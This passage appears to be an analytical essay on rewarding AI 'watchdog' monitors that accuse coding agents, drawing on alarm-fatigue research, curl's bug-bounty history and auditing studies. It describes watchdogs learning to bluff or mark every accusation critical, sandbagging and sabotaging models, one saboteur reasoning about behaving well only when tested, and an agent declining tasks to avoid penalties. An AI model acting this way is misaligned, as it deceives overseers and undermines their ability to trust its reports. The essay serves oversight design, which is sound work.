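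Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range (a failure) and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect.

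| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to detect failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

The alarm prone to false alarms did more harm than the one prone to misses, and students who used it did worse than those with no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms but took much longer to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false ones. Their bias towards answering yes or no did not differ measurably from the other groups'. With about eight students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the fall in d′ suggests that false alarms did more than make people sceptical.

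The false alarms also affected what students did when the alarm was silent. Silence was always correct in that group, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even during silence, they controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Reasonable doubt about the alarms that did sound doesn't explain this. Dixon and colleagues propose, among other explanations, that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system. If reviewers reacted the same way to a watchdog, they would also waste time rechecking sessions it had correctly passed.

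Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, with pilots who flew simulated drones, had suggested the same but were too small to settle it. In one, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention away from their other tasks. Later laboratory studies have also found that false alarms affect both how people respond to an alarm and how they act when it is silent, though the relative size of the two effects varies. Older work also supports the finding that an alarm can be worse than none. In 1985, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an automated aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low, as Wickens and Colcombe recount in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007).

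The 80 trials took only 40 minutes, so none of these students was tired in the ordinary sense. Reviewers who read accusations for months might do worse because they are bored and overworked, or better because they learn which kinds of accusation to distrust.

### Air traffic controllers and nurses

The strongest contrary evidence comes from air traffic controllers doing their real jobs. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 497 alerts at five American control centres and found that 47% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to stop paying attention. A journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), uses 495 alerts and gives the share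 of false ones as 45%, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts did have more non-responses, but a good reviewer should leave false alerts unanswered, and there was no evidence that controllers were ignoring true ones.

The controllers could do this because they didn't depend on the alerts. They were already watching the aircraft, and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. People reviewing a watchdog's accusations are usually in a similar position to controllers facing those harder conflicts. They haven't watched the agent's session, and they need the watchdog because nobody could watch 10,000 sessions. Roughly half of the controllers' alerts were also true, compared with one in 13 of the watchdog's accusations.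 The study is good evidence that false alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones, but it is weaker evidence about how someone would handle 108 unfamiliar session records.

The rate of unhelpful alerts also depends on how "unhelpful" is defined. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres of this kind were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert can correctly identify two converging aircraft and still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with them. In the invoice dispute, an accusation that the agent disabled the refund test would be a nuisance if the engineers had already read the agent's note and restored the test.

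Hospital monitors come closer to the number of alarms a watchdog might raise. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco recorded more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent, from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. About 89% of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they examined were false. In a 2015 study of a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses. Nurses responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but the nurses may also have reasonably judged each new alarm less likely to need action, or had more to do when there were many alarms.

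The most effective changes have removed alarms instead of urging staff to pay attention. On a heart unit at Boston Medical Center, staff changed the default limits for heart-rate alarms, silenced a class of minor warnings that usually stopped on their own, and upgraded the remaining heart-rate alarms so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89%. Other changes may have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. The equivalent for a watchdog would be to stop sending people accusations about conduct that wouldn't matter even if it had happened.

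### People paid to accuse software

Software companies have long used bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A researcher receives money if the maintainers confirm the flaw and usually nothing if they do not. In the terms used earlier, the report is the accusation, R is the bounty, and L is little more than the time spent writing the report. That time used to deter unfounded reports, but AI tools have reduced it to a few minutes.

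The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on perhaps thirty billion devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained throughout 2025 about AI-written reports of invented flaws. According to his weekly email, in one week that December the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a website that manages bug bounties, and confirmed none.

Stenberg tried several remedies before he gave up on the bounty. As LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported, he first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the reports. These measures were all attempts to raise L, and they failed mainly because the accusers could lie or escape the penalty. A developer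 training a watchdog has an advantage, because the model cannot avoid a penalty by opening a new account.

The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. Less than two weeks later, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still worthless. The project had also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but Stenberg soon called the move a mistake. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

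After that, reports became better and more frequent. In *High-Quality Chaos*, from April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, slightly higher than before AI-written reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI, but invented flaws were no longer a problem.

Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than twenty, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Ending the bounty probably did discourage people who were only after money, but it didn't reduce the number of reports for long.

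Google's experience suggests that rewards still matter. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid. By contrast, invented flaws almost disappeared at a project that paid nothing. The two programmes differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test, but the contrast is what the threshold formula predicts when a failed accusation carries almost no penalty.

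### Accurate reports can exhaust people too

Better reports did not make the curl maintainers' work easier. An accurate report demands more work than an obviously false one, which a reviewer can dismiss in a minute. Each report took time to verify, and a confirmed flaw also needed a patch and a public advisory. By May the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg noted that 18 once arrived in 24 hours, as many as would have arrived in two months two years earlier. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described an unprecedented mental strain, worried about burnout among his teammates and wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

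In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days and could again review new features and fix gaps in the documentation. They had feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg counted seven in the first week of August, and the project confirmed one of them. The break seems to have helped these reviewers without doing obvious damage, though Stenberg acknowledged that attackers might have benefited in ways nobody had noticed yet. A company that paused its watchdog reviews for a month while its agents kept working would be taking a larger risk.

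The project also began to demand more before calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg said he intended to reject more claims about odd combinations of options that no real user would try. From 26 October, the project required people to report lesser flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them. The stricter standard is reasonable in that the maintainers announced it and explained their reasons, but overload caused it, and some claims they would have upheld a year earlier now fail.

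In early November, an automated scanning service from Anthropic sent the project 45 alleged vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports described real faults. They classified three others as not even bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but much too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He added that the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

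A watchdog's accusation can fail in the same way. The coding agent may really have disabled the refund test and left a careless note about it, without doing anything dangerous. The accusation would count as false in a precision score, just like one the watchdog made up, although a reviewer might be glad to know what the agent did. If reviewers can only uphold or reject, they must either exaggerate the fault or throw away useful information.

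Ignoring such a scanner would also be risky. Shortly before the curl project enrolled, a researcher at Anthropic used the same service to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and the project brought forward its October release to fix it. A maintainer who had learned to skip the scanner's reports might have missed it.

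AI accusations can also reach people who never asked for them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The incident didn't involve a debate reward, so it is not evidence about zero-sum training.

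### What tired reviewers teach the watchdog

If human decisions determine the watchdog's reward, the reviewers' habits affect its training. A reviewer with too much to read may start to decide some accusations without reading them. Let f be the share of accusations decided unread, and suppose the rest survive review at the usual rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Dismissing the unread accusations multiplies both survival rates by 1 − f, while approving them moves both rates towards 1. The table shows the watchdog's average reward when R = L = 1 and reviewers leave half of the accusations unread.

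| | s1 | s0 | Reward for accusing a guilty agent | Reward for accusing an innocent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read everything | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Half dismissed unread | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Half approved unread | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

Dismissing accusations by default teaches this watchdog to keep quiet, which may be useful at first. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of accusations unread, the watchdog has to be 67% sure of guilt, instead of 43%, before an accusation is worth making. It therefore makes fewer and better accusations, and reviewers may catch up. But once they dismiss more than 44% unread, even an accusation that the watchdog knows to be true loses on average. The watchdog's best strategy is then to report nothing, which leaves reviewers with no accusations to read and no protection. Dismissals also change what the accused agent learns,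 because in a strictly zero-sum game a guilty agent that averaged −0.8 when accused now averages +0.1.

A watchdog rewarded under the 1 − r rule would keep making accusations, because a dismissed accusation doesn't reduce its reward, and it would learn which ones people open. Suppose reviewers read 90% of the accusations marked critical and half of the others. Marking an accusation critical then raises its chance of success from 45% to 81% if it is true and from 10% to 18% if it is false, so the watchdog gains by marking them all critical. Bounty hunters already do this. LWN quotes the remark that "every report is labeled critical".

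Unlike dismissal by default, approval by default increases the number of accusations. Once reviewers approve more than 37.5% of accusations unread, s0 rises above one half and the watchdog gains on average by accusing agents it knows to be innocent. It then does best to accuse in all 10,000 sessions, which gives reviewers even more to read and a stronger temptation to approve without reading. Nothing in this loop slows it down, and the accused agents lose reward for harmless behaviour in the meantime.

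People may also approve an accusation after reading it because they trust the system that made it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers assessed a language model's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They had several weeks to check the answers online, and after doing so they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with only four questions per person, people who consulted a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. When people also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not measurably different from the model's own score.

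So more time to investigate might not prevent approval by default, if people spend it looking for support for what they have just read. They would then resemble the AI judges that treated a critic's objection as testimony. These experiments are only partly comparable to reviewing a watchdog's accusations, because the model in them was usually right. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debate over several turns. Reviewers who know that only one accusation in 13 is true have less reason to defer to the watchdog. The risk that they defer too readily is greater if they learn to trust it during training, where half of the cases may be dangerous and almost all its accusations are true, and still trust it as much in deployment.

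Tired reviewers will probably fall into the habit of making whichever decision takes less work. They will tend to dismiss accusations if upholding one means writing an incident report and stopping a colleague's project, and to uphold them if dismissing one means explaining in writing why the agent was safe. The developer can therefore influence the watchdog's training just by how it designs the review form.

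Careless record-keeping can lead reviewers to dismiss even more accusations. Suppose that reviewers check 8 of the 108 upheld accusations, as in the matching example, and confirm 0.6 on average. If the developer records the 100 unread accusations as false, the watchdog's precision appears to be about 0.6%, although it is about 7.5% among the 8 that reviewers read. If reviewers then check accusations at the lower rate, they will check fewer than one in a hundred, confirm almost nothing and conclude that the watchdog is even less precise.

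These effects follow from the reward formula. The mathematics experiments could not have shown them, because their judges were AI models, which do not tire. But an AI judge trained on the decisions of tired reviewers can still learn their habits of dismissing or approving accusations, and it would keep those habits even after the reviewers had rested.

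## Which changes to the reward reduce false accusations, and what do they cost?

Changing the reward might prevent false accusations, whereas rebuttals, checks and human review deal with them after the watchdog has made them. Developers can penalize the watchdog for failed accusations, limit how many it can make, test it on cases whose answers they already know, or train several watchdogs with different penalties. Each change also suppresses some true accusations or has another drawback for the developer.

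### Fining accusations that fail

After their critics had learned to condemn every solution, Wells and colleagues suggested a large penalty for any critique that the solver can show to be false. They did not test this penalty, and they were unsure whether such patches would make debate robust or leave developers fixing one failure after another.

Their penalty is narrower than the fine L in the threshold formula, which applies to every rejected accusation. Their penalty spares a watchdog that was right but couldn't prove it. The table compares the two using invented figures. An upheld accusation earns 1 under both. The flat fine subtracts 1 for any rejected accusation. The targeted fine subtracts 2 if the accused shows the accusation is spurious, and nothing if the judge merely finds it unproven.

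| Accusation | Upheld | Unproven | Shown to be spurious | Average reward, flat fine | Average reward, targeted fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, easy to prove | 90% | 9% | 1% | +0.80 | +0.88 |
| True, hard to prove | 40% | 58% | 2% | −0.20 | +0.36 |
| False | 20% | 40% | 40% | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The two fines deter false accusations equally well here. But with the flat fine, a watchdog is better off staying silent about a threat it can't easily prove, even if it is certain the threat is real. The targeted fine makes reporting such a threat the better choice once the watchdog is about 63% sure.

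The targeted fine gives a guilty agent a reason to call every accusation false. If the agent convinces the judge 20% of the time instead of 2%, a true accusation that is hard to prove earns nothing on average. The fine also favours vague accusations, because one that wins one time in five and that the accused can never disprove earns +0.2 on average. The developer would still need a small fine for unproven accusations, or a rule that every accusation must include a way to check it.

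Ancient Athens had a similar rule. The city relied on volunteers to bring public prosecutions, and a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring such cases again. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates remarks that his accuser Meletus would have owed the fine if two other men had not supported the prosecution. A prosecutor needed about half the votes to win but only a fifth to escape the fine, so the law punished those who brought baseless cases without punishing everyone who lost.

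When a judge casts eight votes, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, developers could copy this rule by penalizing a critic that wins fewer than two. If the votes were independent, a bluff with a 10% chance of winning each vote would be penalized 81% of the time, but a true accusation with a 40% chance would be penalized only 11% of the time. In practice, eight votes from one model are not independent, so a bluff that fools the judge once will often fool it several times.

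Economists have studied the same problem in laws that pay people to report corporate fraud. In *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) modelled how these rewards interact with penalties for fraudulent reports and with mistakes by the courts. In the model, larger rewards require tougher penalties, and the scheme fails if the courts are too inaccurate. The threshold formula implies much the same for R, L and the gap between the survival rates. In the economists' model, a whistleblower is punished only if a further court case finds the report fraudulent. A developer could likewise have a second judge decide whether a failed accusation was spurious.

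Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to decide whether programs written for coding contests were correct. In one run, they added a penalty for approving a faulty program, which resembles a watchdog missing a threat rather than making a false accusation. They then tested the model on 210 correct and 420 faulty programs. Their percentages imply that the penalty reduced wrong approvals from 46 to 31 but raised the number of correct programs that the model rejected from 49 to 78. The model thus caught 15 more faulty programs but made 29 more false accusations, and Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of their final version. A penalty for false accusations would presumably have the reverse effect, reducing both false accusations and detections, though not necessarily at the same rate.

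### Rationing accusations

A limit on the number of accusations makes a watchdog choose which suspicions to raise. Suppose it has five suspicions, and the usual survival rates of 0.9 and 0.2 apply.

| Suspicion | Chance that it is true | Chance that the judge upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 83% |
| B | 60% | 62% |
| C | 30% | 41% |
| D | 10% | 27% |
| E | 5% | 24% |

If failed accusations carry no penalty, the watchdog makes all five, and on average about two are true. If it can make only two, it should choose A and B, which are the most likely to succeed. This limit raises precision from 39% to 75% but lowers the average number of true accusations from about two to 1.5.

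Unlike a fine, this limit can be set without knowing the survival rates. If the watchdog learns to bluff and s0 rises to 0.6, all five chances of success go up, but their order stays the same. The order is wrong only if some false accusations are unusually persuasive. For example, if D were persuasive enough for the judge to uphold it 70% of the time, the watchdog would choose A and D, and precision would fall to 50%.

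A limit also has to suit the number of threats, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the watchdog may make 20 accusations in the 10,000 sessions. If ten sessions are dangerous, it can report them all and has at least ten accusations left, which it will use for bluffs if unused ones are worth nothing. If a faulty update makes 40 sessions dangerous, the watchdog has to ignore half of them. An agent could also use up the watchdog's accusations by behaving suspiciously in many harmless sessions before it does anything dangerous.

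The developer can control how sure the watchdog must be before it accuses by subtracting a penalty from its reward for every accusation, to account for the reviewer's time. If an upheld accusation earns 1 and the penalty is k, the watchdog gains by accusing whenever the chance that the accusation will be upheld is above k. Suppose 90% of true accusations and 20% of false ones are upheld. A penalty of 0.3 then makes an accusation worthwhile once the watchdog is 14% sure that it is true, and a penalty of 0.7 raises that threshold to 71%. The developer can raise the penalty when reviewers are busy, but the watchdog then needs much stronger evidence to report a threat than it would on a quiet day.

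### Planting cases with known answers

Developers can plant cases whose truth they already know and base the watchdog's reward in those cases on what the agent did, not on how persuasive the watchdog was. Some would be sessions in which the developers made an agent do something dangerous. Others would be harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as one in which an agent disables a broken test and says so in its notes. A watchdog that was right about a planted case would not lose for lacking proof.

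A few planted cases can deter bluffing if the fine is large. Suppose that 5% of the harmless sessions are planted, the watchdog can't tell which, and failed accusations in ordinary sessions carry no penalty. A bluff in an ordinary session earns 0.2 on average. A fine of 3.8 for each false accusation in a planted session cancels this gain, but if the watchdog gets better at bluffing and s0 rises to 0.6, the fine has to be 11.4. These fines only deter accusations that the watchdog knows to be false. If 5% of dangerous sessions are planted too, and a correct accusation in one earns 1, the fine would have to be about 22 at the original survival rates to deter the watchdog from accusing when it is 50% sure.

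Harmless cases in the training data are as important as dangerous ones. In the training data that Deng and colleagues used, 85% of the programs were faulty, so a model rewarded only for correct verdicts could do well by calling almost everything faulty. The model went from running about five checks per program to less than one. Its reward rose, but its verdicts on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58% correct, so rewarding correct verdicts alone had not taught it to look for evidence.

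Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on proof that it was faulty. A model that rejected a faulty program could earn the full reward of 1 only if it also found an input that made the program fail. Otherwise it earned at most 0.2. Approving a correct program also earned 1, so inventing a fault could not earn more. After this training, the model found failing inputs for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%, and the accuracy of its verdicts on a set of both correct and faulty programs rose from 71% to 87%.

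Requiring proof still discourages accusations that are hard to prove. Let p be the model's probability that a program is faulty, and c the chance of finding a counterexample if it is. Ignoring the small partial rewards, rejecting the program earns p·c on average and approving it earns 1 − p, so rejecting earns more only when p is above 1/(1 + c). With c at 63%, the model has to be 61% sure that the program is faulty. For subtle faults that it can demonstrate only 30% of the time, it has to be 77% sure.

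Planted cases may also have less influence than their number suggests. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of their questions, the models' ability to convince the judge carried over to new questions better than their mathematical skill did. They infer that even a few questions on which a model can fool the judge might have a large effect. A watchdog that learns to bluff in ordinary debates could therefore keep bluffing even if it practices honesty on planted cases.

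### How often do auditors accuse harmless models?

Auditing agents are the closest existing systems to watchdogs. They are AI systems that investigate another model for hidden or dangerous behaviour, though they usually examine the whole model instead of a single session. Many tests of these agents can't measure false accusations, because every model in them has the behaviour the agent is looking for, so an agent could accuse every model without being penalised. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes one such test, in which an agent identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents.

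In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Their auditing agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one of them was right, so it could make up to nine false accusations without penalty. False leads still made the agent less successful. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions. Agents with this tool succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 36% for agents that could only chat with the model.

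*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included harmless models in its tests. AI companies let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and some customers may use this to remove the model's safeguards. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, examined eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models 20 times each, scoring their risk from 0 to 10. The alarm threshold determines how many attacks the auditor detects and how many false alarms it raises.

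| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models, read the training examples, run a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of this, plus get a summary of the training examples | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of this, plus write and run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

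The auditor with all the tools detected the most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but when no false alarms were allowed, it detected far fewer than the auditor with the fewest of these tools. The extra tools also made it more suspicious of some harmless models. These figures are imprecise, because a 1% rate means only one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. Some of the alarms may not have been entirely false, since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

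If the auditor with all the tools kept the same error rates in 10,000 cases, ten of them malicious, it would make five or six true accusations and about 100 false ones, for a precision of about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 is an older model, and newer ones may do better, but their false alarm rate would have to be far below 1% to raise precision much.

People also accuse harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built two models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and three harmless ones. The team could give the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false accusations. A second team spent 160 person-hours looking for the guilty models, but accused all three harmless ones and missed one of the guilty ones. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, it judged only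 two of the five correctly.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in a similar game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of their five models sabotaged Anthropic's work and had not been trained to hide it. An auditor who read an auditing agent's findings correctly identified all five models within two hours, but did not rule out sabotage by the two harmless ones. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations in the overall report.

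The results probably differ in large part because of the models used. Taylor and colleagues built harmless models to look guilty, whereas Treutlein and colleagues built guilty models that did not try to look harmless. A developer who plants only obvious cases could therefore overestimate a watchdog's precision. Neither game had enough harmless models to estimate a false-accusation rate. All the harmless models in these three studies had also received extra training, so the rate for ordinary models could be lower. Treutlein and colleagues note that even their harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released model did.

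### Can the watchdog recognise a planted case?

A watchdog that can recognise planted cases can be honest in those and bluff in the rest. If it recognises 90% of them, the fine in the earlier example has to be ten times as large, or 38 instead of 3.8. If it recognises all of them, no fine will deter it from bluffing, and its record on planted cases will look perfect.

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an instruction to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it had considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust, and more freedom to do real sabotage later. This saboteur was an accused model, but a watchdog able to reason this way could also behave well only when it suspected a test. Treutlein and colleagues left the study of saboteurs that adapt to being tested for future work.

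Real sessions are harder to recognise as tests than made-up ones. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed re-examining some AI work that had already passed review, with perhaps 100 times the usual effort. A developer could use such investigations to find out whether a watchdog's accusations were true. If the developer chose which sessions to investigate only after the watchdog had made its decisions, the sessions would contain no clue that they would be investigated.

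At 100 times the usual 20 minutes, each investigation would take about 33 hours, and 50 of them would take nearly 1,700 hours. Since only one session in a thousand is dangerous, 50 sessions chosen at random would probably all be harmless. Developers would learn whether the watchdog accuses innocent agents, but almost nothing about whether it misses guilty ones. They could therefore use real sessions for most of the harmless cases and plant the dangerous ones, as long as the watchdog can't tell planted sessions from real ones by their style.

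### Watchdogs with different penalties

Karnofsky also proposed using a mix of watchdogs with different penalties. Some would face especially large penalties for false alarms, and others for missing problems that somebody later found another way. The cautious watchdogs would rarely raise an alarm, but their alarms would probably be true, so one could be enough to act on even if people were bad at judging disputes between AIs. The sensitive watchdogs would miss fewer problems but raise many false alarms.

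Suppose a cautious watchdog accuses the agent in four of the ten dangerous sessions and two harmless ones. A sensitive watchdog accuses it in those same six sessions, plus five more dangerous ones and 498 more harmless ones. Reviewers who start with the cautious watchdog's accusations find four threats in six checks. Finding the other five would take 503 more checks, so the developer might respond to the remaining accusations in a way that takes less work, such as running automatic tests. The drawback of the mixed group is therefore mostly the work of deciding what to do with the sensitive watchdog's additional accusations, because if people ignore them, the group catches only four threats.

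Adjusting the rewards seems a fairly easy way to make a critic more suspicious or more lenient. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes critics that classified answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong. The suspicious critic earned 0.8 for recognising a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognising a right one, and the lenient critic earned the reverse. To maximise its expected reward, the suspicious critic should call an answer wrong once it is 43% sure, and the lenient one only once it is 57% sure. Compared with a critic that earned the same for both, the suspicious critic approved fewer of the right answers, but a larger share of the answers it approved were right. The lenient critic showed the opposite pattern. These critics didn't have to persuade a judge, so the results show only that rewards can shift a critic's standards.

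Karnofsky suggested being more careful when more watchdogs raise an alarm. If ten sensitive watchdogs each accused the agent in 90% of dangerous sessions and 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes were independent, at least five would accuse it in nearly all the dangerous sessions but, on average, in fewer than one of the 9,990 harmless ones. If they all made the same mistakes, ten accusations would be no more informative than one, and the developer would again face 500 false alarms. Karnofsky therefore wanted the watchdogs to differ in size, starting point and access to the accused's internal states. He acknowledged that this variety could produce more false alarms and more disputes to settle.

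### Paying for a share of the flaws

A developer who worries that a group of watchdogs will collude could make them compete by dividing a fixed reward of 1 between them, according to the share of all the flaws that each one finds. But this rewards watchdogs for the number of flaws they find.

Suppose two watchdogs each report two real flaws in an agent's work, and the judge accepts all four. Each watchdog earns 0.5. If one of them adds 20 invented flaws and the judge accepts four of those, it now has six of the eight accepted flaws and earns 0.75. The other's best response is to do the same. Both then earn 0.5 again, but the judge has 44 claims to examine instead of four.

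The incentive to invent flaws is strongest when the agent has done nothing wrong. If both watchdogs were honest, neither would report a flaw, so the first to get an invented flaw accepted would take the whole reward. Almost all the 10,000 sessions are harmless, so most of the watchdogs' reward would come from invented flaws. They could also gain by reporting one real flaw as several small ones. Rewarding the watchdogs only for finding planted flaws, and penalising them for claims known to be false, would help, but it would require planted cases that they can't recognise.

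### When the accused stops working

Karnofsky suggested "skewed reinforcement", meaning especially large penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect. He argued more generally that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less rewarding. But large penalties also fall on agents that the judge wrongly convicts, which limits how large they can be.

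Suppose that an agent earns 2 for a dangerous shortcut that nobody detects, 1 for doing the work honestly and 0 for declining the task. A convicted agent loses its reward and pays a penalty P. The supervisor convicts it for 5% of shortcuts and for a share f of honest work. Honest work is then better than the shortcut only if

(1 − f) − f·P > 0.95 × 2 − 0.05·P,

and better than declining the task only if P is less than (1 − f)/f.

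| Honest work wrongly convicted | Penalty needed to deter shortcuts | Penalty above which the agent does best to decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | None |
| 1% | 23 | 99 |
| 2% | 31 | 49 |
| 4% | 94 | 24 |

If the wrongful conviction rate is 4%, no penalty of any size will make the agent work honestly. A penalty large enough to deter the shortcut also makes it safer for the agent to do nothing, or at least nothing that a watchdog might question. On these figures, the supervisor has to keep wrongful convictions below about 2.6%. If it detected fewer shortcuts, it would need a larger penalty and even fewer wrongful convictions.

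The supervisor might also be wrong about how many shortcuts it detects. If it believed that it caught half of them, it would think that almost any penalty was enough, but if it really caught only 5%, taking shortcuts would still increase the expected reward.

The watchdog's reward affects whether the developer can meet these conditions. In the running example, the watchdog accuses the agent in 1% of harmless sessions and the judge upholds 20% of those accusations, so f is 0.2%. If the watchdog learned to accuse in every session, f would rise to 20%, and the agent would do best to decline every task if the penalty were above 4.

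Wrongful convictions do less damage when they don't carry a heavy penalty. *OS-Themis* (2026), which concerns rewards for AI agents that operate software through its screens, argues that a developer can accept leaving a few more good attempts unrewarded if this prevents many more bad ones from being rewarded. However, if good attempts rarely earn anything, training slows and may become less stable. In this analysis, an unrewarded attempt earns nothing, whereas a wrongly convicted agent may also receive a large penalty.
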